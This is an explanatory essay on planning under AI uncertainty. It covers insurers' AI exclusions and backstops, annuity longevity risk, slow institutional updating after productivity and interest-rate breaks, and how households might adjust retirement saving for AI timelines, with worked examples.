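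Insurers had the same problem with nuclear power before the first large US plants opened. In the 1950s, private insurers together would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped the industry's liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge that every reactor owner must pay if any reactor has a serious accident. Private insurance now pays the first $500 million, and the shared charge raises the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle damages above that amount.

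Government cover can be much cheaper than private cover. Kunreuther and colleagues report that several US states set up funds to pay for leaks from underground fuel tanks, at implied premiums of about a tenth of the commercial price. This gap doesn't show that private insurers overcharge. Their aversion to ambiguity could explain part of it, but so could states charging less than the leaks would cost.

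### How insurers have treated AI

Most business insurance policies used to make no mention of AI, so insurers could have had to pay for many of the losses it caused. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to the early 2000s, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies might cover hacking. They then excluded hacking from those policies and began selling separate cyber insurance.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, for use from January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover under a general liability policy for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate might lose cover for a later claim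 on that job. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation could be enough to remove cover.

Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 records of AI exclusions in state filings by the end of July 2026, and 2,369 of them were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. These are filings, not policies. An executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using the forms. The insurer AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no plans to apply it. A filing like that keeps an option open, like the cancellable lease in the previous section.

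State regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites reporting by The Information. By contrast, some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, and in March four Chinese government agencies told insurers to develop cover for AI and other priority technologies.

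*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the most detailed account of the problem. The two main obstacles it describes are that insurers can't see how their customers use AI, and that thousands of customers may rely on the same AI model, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. The unknown claim rate in the example above has the same effect, because it applies to every policy. Past losses are a poor guide to the size of a claim, since they range from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

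Insurers selling new AI policies try to get around these obstacles by measuring AI systems and keeping coverage limits low. Munich Re's policy pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company covers up to $50 million, but only for systems that pass an audit and then quarterly tests. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk itself, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). These limits are small for the largest companies. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one settlement.

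CSIS warns that widespread exclusions could halt AI adoption in the worst case. Its research was funded by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI systems, and one of the main recommendations is to license such auditors. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated, since existing policies pay some AI claims and a separate market is likely to develop, as it did for cyber risks. The law firm Jones Day (2026) also argues that cyber or property policies may cover some business interruptions that AI causes. AI adoption has kept growing, but many of the exclusions are too new to have affected it much.

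An industry report from July 2026, with co-authors from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a backstop modelled on nuclear liability. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from a disaster, and an industry-funded pool would add tens of billions. The hard part would be defining the disaster, because a defective AI model, unlike a reactor at a known site, might cause small losses in thousands of companies before anybody noticed their common cause.

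### Promises that cannot be repriced

Annuity providers face a problem closer to a long-term planner's. They take a lump sum and promise an income for life, and they can't charge more if customers live longer than expected. Life insurers that guarantee premiums for decades are also locked in, but they lose money when customers die sooner than expected.

Suppose a provider promises a 65-year-old $10,000 a year and expects to pay it for 20 years. If its investments earn 3%, it needs about $149,000 at the start. If medical progress extends the payments to 25 years, it would have needed about $174,000, or 17% more. Selling more annuities doesn't reduce this risk, because a treatment that slowed ageing would lengthen most customers' lives.

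The British insurer Equitable Life was badly damaged by a risk it misjudged. Until 1988, it sold pensions that gave customers the right to convert their savings into an income at a guaranteed rate. The guarantee looked nearly worthless while interest rates were high, but it became very valuable in the 1990s as rates fell and people lived longer. Equitable tried to recover the cost by paying smaller bonuses to customers who used the guarantee, but Britain's highest court ruled against the company in July 2000. Facing a bill of about £1.5 billion, it closed to new customers that December.

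Providers protect themselves first by holding reserves. European rules require enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 200. For longevity, the standard calculation assumes that death rates at every age immediately and permanently fall by 20%. By a rough estimate, that adds less than two years to life expectancy at 65, so capital set by this test alone would not cover the five extra years in the example.

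They can also hedge. Long-term bonds protect a provider against falling interest rates, because the bonds gain value when the promised income becomes more expensive to fund. If people live longer, a company that also sells life insurance pays fewer death claims, but this is only a partial hedge because life insurance customers tend to be younger and many of their policies expire before old age.

A longevity swap is more direct. Suppose a provider expects 600 of its 1,000 customers to be alive in 15 years. It agrees to pay a reinsurer 600 people's income for that year, plus a fee, and the reinsurer agrees to pay the income of everyone still alive. If 700 are alive, the reinsurer pays for the extra 100. This works as long as the reinsurer can pay. If AI led to a sudden jump in lifespans everywhere, every reinsurer that had sold such swaps would lose money at the same time.

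### What a planner can copy

An AI exclusion can reflect uncertainty about the claim rate, so it should not be treated as a forecast. In the example with 1,000 policies, an insurer might exclude the risk with the unknown rate and accept the one with the known rate, even though it expects 10 claims from each. Standard US home insurance excludes nuclear accidents, but that does not imply that one is likely. The AI exclusions also concern ordinary lawsuits over, for example, defamation or defective products. An insurer that renews its policies every year does not need to predict when AI will transform the economy.

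A planner should check what a forecast already includes before copying the insurers' extra charge for ambiguity. Suppose a university averages several experts' timelines and gets a 20% chance of a collapse in demand for degrees within 15 years. That average already reflects the experts' disagreement, so raising it to 25% because they disagree would count the disagreement twice, as the underwriter does by adding a margin on top of the actuary's. If the university couldn't survive the collapse, the size of the loss is a good reason to spend more on protection, but not to raise the probability.

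Payout limits are easier to imitate. A city could decide that no single project may put more than 5% of its annual budget at risk, regardless of the forecast. It may then have to shrink or reject its best project if that project is large, but nobody has to agree on a probability.

Yearly repricing is usually impractical, because lenders won't renegotiate a 30-year loan annually and a power plant is useless until it is finished. A review clause, which sets dates or conditions for changing the terms, is more realistic. It works best if it also fixes the formula for those changes in advance, as an adaptive plan does. Some annuities already work this way. If the provider in the earlier example could adjust the income as soon as it learned that payments would last 25 years, it would pay about $8,500 a year instead of $10,000 and need no extra money.

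But the customer would then lose 15% of their retirement income. A review clause moves a loss from one party to the other, who may be less able to bear it or demand a better price for accepting it. A large company renting offices can probably cope with a rent review, but a pensioner aged 85 can't go back to work.

Planners who count on a government backstop should ask whether the government could still pay. After a terrorist attack, most of the economy keeps working and can cover the losses through taxes. In an AI boom that displaces workers, the state could lose much of its tax revenue just when it needed the money for a rescue.

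## How fast have institutions adjusted to past structural breaks?

US insurers went from no AI exclusions to thousands of filings in about a year. Institutions that forecast economic growth or promise pensions have usually taken much longer to react to structural breaks. Some of the delay was reasonable given the data they had. Other institutions reorganised for a change that never came.

### The productivity breaks of 1973 and 1995

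Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, largely determines how fast wages can rise. In the US it grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5% in the 1970s and nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. Economists usually date the two breaks to 1973 and 1995. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates of trend growth that forecasters published at the time.

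The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put trend growth at 2.8% in early 1970. It lowered the figure to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, taking about six years after the break to recognise the full slowdown. Academic economists didn't begin to agree that growth had slowed until the late 1970s.

Recognising the acceleration took about five years. The table shows estimates of trend growth, in percent a year, from January or February of each year.

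| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Private forecasters, who answer the survey in the last row, adjusted no faster than the government. All three estimates were flat or falling in 1997, two years into the boom.

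The forecasters had a good excuse, because the official data were wrong. In early 1997, the data showed productivity growth of 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996, which looked like a slowdown. Two years later, statisticians had revised the 1996 figure to 2.5%. In late 1999, they also changed how they measured output, which raised measured growth for earlier years and helps explain why all three forecasts jumped in 2000.

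Even with perfect data, forecasters would have been unsure for years. Edge and colleagues note that productivity growth normally varies from year to year by about as much as the trend shifted. If both figures are 1.5 percentage points, the average of four years' growth has a standard error of 0.75 points. It would therefore take four years for the new average to be two standard errors from the old trend, which is roughly when a careful statistician would start to believe the trend had changed.

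### The updating rule

Studies of this kind often describe forecasters with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (latest observation − old estimate)

The number k is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. Suppose trend growth jumps from 1.5% to 3% and stays there, without noise. A forecaster with k = 0.1 raises the forecast to 1.65% after one year and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each later year. After n years, the forecaster has closed a share 1 − (1 − k)^n of the original gap.

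| k per year | Gap closed after 5 years | Gap closed after 10 years | Years to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 33% | 56% | 8.5 |
| 0.100 | 41% | 65% | 6.6 |
| 0.115 | 46% | 71% | 5.7 |
| 0.219 | 71% | 92% | 2.8 |

Edge and colleagues used k = 0.115 as their main value, based on earlier research, and also tried 0.078 and 0.219. They applied the rule to the data that forecasters had in each year and compared the results with the published estimates. A k of about 0.10 best matched the changes in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the main value also reproduced the survey's dips in 1997 and 2002. With k = 0.219, the rule produced bigger swings than those in the real forecasts.

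The best k depends on how much the trend moves compared with the noise. If φ (phi) is the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise, then

k = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

A k of 0.115 is right if the trend typically moves each year by about an eighth as much as the noise. If the trend moves as much as the noise, k should be 0.62. Economists can't estimate this ratio well. One study that Edge and colleagues cite could not rule out a k of zero, which would mean never updating.

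Slow learning also affects interest rates. In Edge and colleagues' model, long-term real rates rise only gradually after productivity accelerates, because people at first mistake the acceleration for a temporary one. This is another reason bond yields may not rise promptly in a boom, although investors who follow AI closely don't have to wait for productivity statistics.

### Pension funds and falling bond yields

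A US public pension fund has to assume what annual return its investments will earn. It also uses this assumed return as its discount rate, to convert future payments into today's value. A higher assumption therefore makes its promised pensions look cheaper.

According to Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2021*, the average return assumed by public pension plans fell from 8.05% in 2001 to 7.03% in 2021, while the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds fell from 5.49% to 2.13%. Equable, a non-profit that studies public pensions, calculates that the assumed return would have been about 4.3% in 2021 if it had kept pace with interest rates. Keeping the 2001 margin over the 30-year yield would have given 4.7%.

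The updating rule gives a fairer comparison, because nobody expects a fund to follow every move in the bond market. If the yield had fallen steadily over those 20 years, a fund that followed it with k = 0.1 would have cut its assumption by about two points. The actual cut of one point corresponds to a k of less than 0.04. By this measure, pension funds updated less than half as fast as productivity forecasters, even though bond yields are published daily and aren't revised.

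Much of the adjustment was also to inflation forecasts. *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2024), from the National Association of State Retirement Administrators (NASRA), separates expected inflation from the assumed real return. The average assumed real return rose from 4.21% in 2002 to 4.44% in 2022, because funds had lowered their inflation forecasts by more than their total return forecasts. They were therefore counting on slightly higher real returns while safe investments paid much less. NASRA attributes part of the rise to larger holdings of private equity and similar assets, which funds expect to earn more.

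These assumptions proved too high for most of the period. Reason Foundation's *Annual Pension Solvency and Performance Report*, from a think tank that campaigns for pension reform, puts the average return over 24 years at 6.62%. But a fund that had cut its assumption to 4.3% in 2021 would have raised contributions sharply just before conditions improved. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* reports that returns have since beaten the average target, now 6.9%, four years in a row. The 30-year Treasury yield was back at 5.23% in late November 2026, so the average assumption is now 1.7 points above it, compared with 2.6 in 2001 and 4.9 in 2021. The funds that adjusted slowly were lucky that interest rates rose again, and a planner can't count on the next break reversing.

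### Longer lives than forecasters expected

The errors in mortality forecasts lasted even longer. In 2012, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that forecasters had underestimated lifespans whatever method they used, and called the errors "large and one-sided" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *What If Life Expectancy Grows Faster*, 2012). The average underestimate was about three years (BenefitsPRO, 2012). The IMF's *Seven Billion Reasons to Worry* (2012) reports that people were living much longer than forecasters had expected even ten years earlier.

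A pension scheme that assumes mortality will stay the same can underestimate how long it will have to pay pensions. Official figures in Hansard (2004), the record of the UK parliament, show that a 65-year-old British man could expect to live another 12.3 years at 1974 death rates and 16.1 years at 2002 rates. A scheme that used the 1974 rates for men retiring at 65 in 2002 would have planned for almost four years too few, and their pensions would have lasted about 31% longer than expected on average.

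Real schemes usually allowed for some increase in life expectancy, so their errors were smaller. The UK's Pensions Regulator estimated that two extra years of life could add 5% to a scheme's cost, according to the Pensions Institute's *Apocalyptic demography* (2008). At that rate, a three-year error would add about 7.5%. The OECD warned of shortfalls above 10% where pension providers did not properly account for longevity, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Time Running Out on Longevity Risk, Warns OECD*.

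Britain's Government Actuary's Department says models typically underestimated improvements in mortality from the 1980s to the 2000s, but that improvements slowed markedly from about 2011. Forecasters who had just adjusted to the faster pace would then have begun to overestimate lifespans.

### Do forecasters underreact to news?

These cases could be unrepresentative, since people remember the breaks that surprised everyone. Surveys that collect forecasts every few months allow a broader test. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) compared changes in average forecasts with the errors that remained afterwards. If forecasters used all the available information at once, nobody could predict their errors from their latest revisions.

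Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence that average forecasts adjust too slowly, both in the US and internationally, among professionals and other groups. For example, if the average inflation forecast rises from 2% to 3%, but inflation typically turns out to be 4% after a revision like that, forecasters moved only half as far as they should have.

An average forecast can adjust slowly even if every forecaster is sensible, because each sees only part of the news. But Fuhrer, an economist at the Boston Fed, found that individuals underreact too. He used individual answers from two surveys of professional forecasters, one American and one European, and from the University of Michigan's survey of consumers.

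Even careful forecasters can underreact. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that rational forecasters would make the same kinds of error if they were still learning how the economy behaves over long periods. This explanation fits professional forecasts of interest rates and the CBO's forecasts of GDP growth. Farmer and colleagues doubt that inattention is the cause, since professionals follow the data constantly. If they are right, telling forecasters to pay more attention wouldn't help much.

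Benjamin Todd's scoring of recent AI forecasts suggests that when forecasters bring their timelines forward, they should have moved further. But Kokotajlo has since reversed the 2025 revision, so a planner who extrapolated it would have gone in the wrong direction.

### Two breaks that never came

In February 1976, a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries.

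Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December after some people developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

Preparing for a pandemic was still reasonable. The US population had roughly doubled since 1918, so a pandemic as deadly as that year's would have killed about 1.4 million people. A 1% chance of that is 14,000 expected deaths. Better medicine would have prevented many of those deaths, but $135 million was a modest price for protection.

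The government's mistake was to decide at the same time to produce the vaccine and to give it to everyone. It could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine advisory committee, asked what evidence would justify switching to a stockpile, but officials never set a condition. By October, eight months had passed without an outbreak elsewhere, including a southern-hemisphere winter. The officials' best argument against waiting was that influenza might spread faster than they could vaccinate people, but each month without an outbreak should have weakened that argument.

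The second false alarm grew out of the productivity boom. By January 2001, the CBO had doubled its 1995 estimate of trend productivity growth. That month it projected federal budget surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, and officials began to discuss what would happen when the government ran out of debt to repay. In June, Congress cut taxes by about $1.35 trillion over the decade. In October, the Treasury announced it would stop selling 30-year bonds.

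The government then ran a deficit in every one of those ten years, for a total of about $6 trillion, partly because the CBO's estimate of productivity growth was too high. Edge and colleagues show that the data available in January 2001 put productivity growth in 2000 at 4.4%, which statisticians later revised to 2.8%. Within a year, the CBO lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth from 2.7% to 2.2%, a difference that reduces output per hour by about 5% over a decade.

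However, productivity grew by more than 4% in both 2002 and 2003. The surpluses disappeared mainly because of a recession, lower tax revenue after the stock market fell, the tax cuts themselves, wars and, later, the financial crisis. So forecasters were broadly right about the technology but wrong about its effect on the budget. The same could happen to a government that correctly predicts an AI boom and spends the expected revenue in advance.

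The Treasury's decision to stop selling 30-year bonds was easy to reverse. It resumed sales in February 2006, after a four-year gap noted in Equable Institute's yield data. The tax cuts were much harder to undo, and Congress made most of them permanent in 2013.

Two cases can't show how common false alarms are. False alarms are probably easier to forget than missed breaks, especially if the only harm was that an institution chose not to build something. Other examples include power companies that overestimated demand in the 1970s, transport planners who expected self-driving cars, and early predictions about online courses and radiologists.

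### Why institutions are slow

Noisy data best explain the delay in recognising the productivity breaks. They explain much less of pension funds' delay in adjusting to lower bond yields, because the funds could see yields falling. A fund could reasonably have doubted that low yields would last, but by 2021 yields had been falling for most of 40 years.

Accounting rules gave US public pension funds a reason to delay adjusting to lower interest rates. These funds can base their discount rate on the return they expect to earn, whereas US corporate funds and funds in Canada and Europe have to use rates based on high-quality bonds. *Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates* (Andonov, Bauer and Cremers, 2016) found that when the ten-year Treasury yield fell by about five percentage points, US public funds moved an extra 15% of their portfolios into risky assets, unlike the other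 funds. Holding more risky assets let them justify a high discount rate. Since US corporate funds face the same economy but different rules, the rules are probably part of the cause.

Other accounting rules spread a fund's gains and losses over several years. Under a five-year rule, an unexpected loss of $100 million reduces the fund's reported assets by only $20 million in the first year. This keeps contributions from jumping after every bad year on the stock market, but it also makes a lasting fall in returns look small at first.

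Cutting an assumed return also means politicians must find more money immediately. NASRA estimates that a quarter-point cut raises a plan's annual cost by 2% to 3% of payroll. In 2012, the actuary of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, recommended cutting the assumption from 7.75% to 7.25%, but the board cut it only to 7.5%. According to Andonov and colleagues, New York's state fund raised its assumption from 8% to 8.75% in 1989, which reduced contributions by $325 million a year and helped close a budget deficit. They also found that funds with more politicians on their boards took more risk and used higher discount rates.

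Britain's state pension age is another example of political delay. The government set it at 65 in the mid-1920s, lowered it to 60 for women in 1940, and then did not change it for the rest of the century, according to LCP's *Where next for State Pension Age* (2025). It was clear during that period, even without better forecasts, that people were living longer.

Some pension funds have made it less painful to lower their assumed returns by agreeing in advance when to do it. CalPERS adopted a policy in 2017 that lowers the assumed return after investments do well, when the fund can better afford it. One of Georgia's funds cuts its assumption by a tenth of a percentage point after each year of above-target returns, until it reaches 7%. These rules depend on strong past returns instead of new evidence about future ones, so they would do little to lower the assumption if a structural break began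 with several years of poor returns.

The evidence that staff stay close to their peers is less direct. A pension manager is in less danger when every fund loses money than when only theirs does. Equable Institute finds that the gap between the top and bottom quarters of funds' annual returns fell from an average of 8.6 percentage points in 2007–16 to 4.3 in 2017–26. Managers copying each other could explain this, but so could funds owning shares in the same few giant companies, which would make their returns more alike even if managers ignored each other.

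### When slow updating works

Adjusting slowly (a low k) works well when most surprises are noise, delay does little harm, and changing plans is disruptive. A government that rewrote its budget after every quarter's productivity figures would have made many pointless changes, including one in response to the false slowdown of 1996.

A run of errors in the same direction is a warning sign that k is too low. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and independent, five errors in a row would all fall on the same side only one time in 16. Successive lifespan forecasts aren't fully independent, but forecasters who underestimated lifespans for several decades should have changed their methods much sooner.

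The rule fails badly when a break is far larger than anything in the data. If growth jumped from 2% to the 18% in Korinek and Suh's simulation, a planner using k = 0.1 would expect 3.6% growth after the first year and still less than 9% after five, by which time the economy would have more than doubled. One year of 18% growth would be so far outside the normal range that the planner should abandon the old estimate at once.

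Naming the possible scenarios beforehand helps with a smaller break. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 90% chance that trend productivity growth will stay at 2% and a 10% chance that it will be 4%, with yearly noise of 1.5 points. If growth then averages 4% for five years, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the faster trend to about 90%, and the planner's estimate of trend growth rises to 3.8%. The updating rule with k = 0.1 gives only 2.8%. If the trend is really still 2%, there is only about a 1% chance that five years of data will make the planner consider the 4% trend more likely than the 2% trend.

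This works only if the planner chose roughly the right scenarios and the data are sound, and the 1990s data were unsound. It also takes years, so it doesn't help a planner who has to sign a 30-year contract next month.

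## Should households save less, more or differently?

Households can adjust how much they save every payday, so saving the wrong amount for a year or two costs them little, though doing so for twenty years is hard to repair. People who take AI seriously disagree about whether to save for retirement at all.

### The dispute over retirement saving

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and robots to eventually outnumber people. Everyone would then receive enough income to have whatever they want, whether or not they had worked or saved. Musk is right only if there is enormous abundance and people who own nothing get a share of it, and his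 reasons mostly support the first condition.

Nate Soares also sees no point in retirement saving, but his reason is that he expects AI to kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He still has the 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, that he opened as an engineer at Google, but hasn't paid into it for about ten years. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks the chance that humanity has less than a decade left is above 50%.

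People have acted on similar beliefs before. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in his late twenties. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes a passage from his memoir in which he says that he and his colleague Alain Enthoven both turned down RAND's generous retirement plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg lived to 92. His story shows that people who give up retirement savings because they expect a catastrophe bear the loss themselves if it doesn't happen. It doesn't prove that he overestimated the risk of nuclear war, since only survivors can tell such stories.

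The economist Allison Schrager replied to Musk in a Bloomberg column, republished on Advisor Perspectives, that considers several possible futures. If AI resembles railways or electricity, markets will rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is exceptional and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years, and carers' wages will probably rise because people will still want human company. If the data centres don't pay off, people will obviously need savings. Schrager agrees that savings would be useless after extinction, but says that people shouldn't base their retirement strategy on that possibility.

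Schrager is right that saving is a hedge against an uncertain future, but that doesn't determine how much to save. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can ignore it when deciding, but for someone who puts it at 50%, saving the usual amount means giving up a lot of spending for a retirement that may never come. The column also leaves out the possibility of an economic boom in which AI displaces workers, when savings could matter most.

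The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel put that case at the centre of *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). At present, extra machines are worth less when there aren't enough workers to use them. If AI and robots can do the work, people can keep accumulating capital without running short of labour, and a growing share of income goes to whoever owns the machines. Patel expects the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up with nearly everything. On this view, saving becomes more important. Maresca's model, in which households compete for wealth before AI arrives, leads to the same advice.

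There are two good objections. First, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that most estimates find firms can't easily replace workers with capital, so returns have fallen as capital accumulated. But those estimates come from an economy in which machines still need people, so they are weak evidence about full automation. Second, *against the permanent underclass* accepts that returns on capital may spike, but questions how the owners would keep their position in a society full of angry people without work. A saver who relies on owning capital also relies on courts and governments to keep protecting that ownership.

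### Scaling saving by the odds

As a compromise, some people with short timelines favour multiplying normal retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement. Someone who puts that probability at 50% would save half as much as usual. This rule doesn't follow from the standard theory of saving.

Consider a saver who divides a fixed amount of wealth between now and retirement, with no interest and no other income. Let s be the share saved and p the probability that savings will matter. With log utility, the γ = 1 case from the section on interest rates, the saver chooses s to maximise

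ln(1 − s) + p × ln(s)

Saving slightly more costs 1/(1 − s) in lost enjoyment now and gains p/s on average later. At the best choice the two are equal:

1/(1 − s) = p/s, so s = p/(1 + p)

If savings are certain to matter, p is 1 and the saver puts away 50%. If p is 0.5, the saver puts away 0.5/1.5, or 33%, while the scaling rule gives 25%. The rule cuts saving too much because a saver who puts away less would be poorer in retirement and would value each saved dollar more.

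More cautious people should cut less. For a general γ, an extra dollar is worth consumption to the power −γ, so the condition becomes

(1 − s)^(−γ) = p × s^(−γ)

Raising both sides to the power −1/γ and rearranging gives

s/(1 − s) = p^(1/γ), so s = p^(1/γ) / (1 + p^(1/γ))

With γ = 3 and p = 0.5, p^(1/γ) is 0.794, and the saver puts away 0.794/1.794, or 44%.

| Chance that savings matter | Scaling rule | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 3 |
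|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | 17% | 37% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 32% |

Even a saver who gives retirement only a 10% chance would put away almost a third of their wealth if γ is 3. A commenter made the same point without algebra in one of the two replies to *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter argued that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them.

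The assumption of no other income matters a great deal, though. Suppose the saver will also receive a state pension worth 20% of today's wealth, if there is a retirement. With log utility, the best share to save becomes (p − 0.2)/(1 + p), which is 40% when p is 1 and 20% when p is 0.5, exactly as under the scaling rule. The best share falls to zero once p reaches 20%, because the pension is enough for a retirement that probably won't happen. With γ = 3, the saver still saves 33% at p = 0.5 and stops only when p falls below 1%.

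Soares's choice makes sense given his beliefs, as it would for anyone who thinks retirement is very unlikely, expects some other income if it happens, and can tolerate being fairly poor in that case. Few people meet all three conditions. Someone who accepts the Metaculus median forecast of AGI in 2033 doesn't meet the first, unless they also think AGI would almost certainly make savings useless.

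### When wages fall and capital pays more

The scaling rule assumes that households will not need savings once transformative AI arrives. That would be true after extinction or in the abundance Musk predicts, but not in a boom that displaces labour.

Take a worker who earns $100,000 in the first period and expects $60,000 in the second, from a mixture of work and pension. With no AI, no interest and no impatience, the worker saves $20,000, which leaves $80,000 to spend in each period. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of an ordinary future, a 25% chance that savings won't matter, and a 25% chance of displacement. In displacement, the second-period income falls by 85% to $9,000, as wages do in Korinek and Suh's simulation, while savings double in value. With log utility, and all amounts in thousands of dollars, the best amount to save solves

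1/(100 − s) = 0.5/(s + 60) + 0.25 × 2/(2s + 9)

The worker should save about $27,000, a third more than if AI didn't exist, even though the worker thinks there is a one in four chance that savings will be useless.

| Expected future | Saved with γ = 1 | Saved with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be ordinary | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 50% ordinary, 50% savings don't matter | $0 | $11,000 |
| 50% ordinary, 25% savings don't matter, 25% displacement: | | |
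| – savings keep their value | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| – savings double | $27,000 | $28,000 |
| – savings grow tenfold | $29,000 | $16,000 |

In every row except the first, the chance of transformative AI is 50%. The best choice still ranges from nothing to $35,000, so a household can't use a timeline alone to decide whether to save more or less. It also needs a view on how AI would affect its wages.

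The last row shows a limit to the argument. If savings grow tenfold, a cautious worker can save less than in a world without AI, because a small amount would be enough. Falling wages give people a reason to save more. High returns on capital can strengthen or weaken that reason, depending on how cautious the saver is.

### AI shares as a hedge

A worker who fears displacement could also buy shares in the companies that would profit from it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models what investors would pay for that protection. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's preface, an outline and a set of tests. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated the rest, apart from a few corrections by hand. Chen warns that one result, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as it stands. The share prices below don't depend on that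 result, and they follow from the model's equations.

In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of its earlier level. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends grow to only 1.2 times theirs. Chen sets risk aversion (γ) at 4, ordinary growth at 2% a year, and the value of next year's well-being at 96% of this year's. With γ at 4, a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra dollar 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much as before. AI stocks pay best when the household most needs the money, so investors will pay a high price for them.

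| Annual chance of a singularity | AI share price per dollar of dividends | Other share price per dollar of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1%, with a fifth of singularities causing extinction | $20.50 | $12.00 |

The levels in both columns are far below real share prices, so comparing the columns is more useful than reading either one alone. At a 1% annual chance, AI shares cost twice as much as others for the same dividends. A household that wants to hedge with AI shares may therefore find that other investors have already bid up the price.

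The hedge is also incomplete because ordinary savers can't buy much of the AI capital, which belongs to founders and early investors or will belong to companies that don't exist yet. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, notes that far fewer companies have gone public since 2021. Some of this capital is becoming available. Fortune reported in June that SpaceX and Anthropic were about to list their shares and that retirement funds might have to buy them, but by then early investors had already taken much of the gain.

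Chen doesn't calculate how many AI shares a household should own, but a rough calculation suggests that most couldn't afford enough to cover their losses. If a household that spends $60,000 a year loses a quarter of that, it is short $15,000 a year, or $300,000 over 20 years. In Chen's model, if the singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares rise to about 2.3 times their old price when it happens. To gain $300,000, the household would need to own more than $200,000 of AI shares beforehand.

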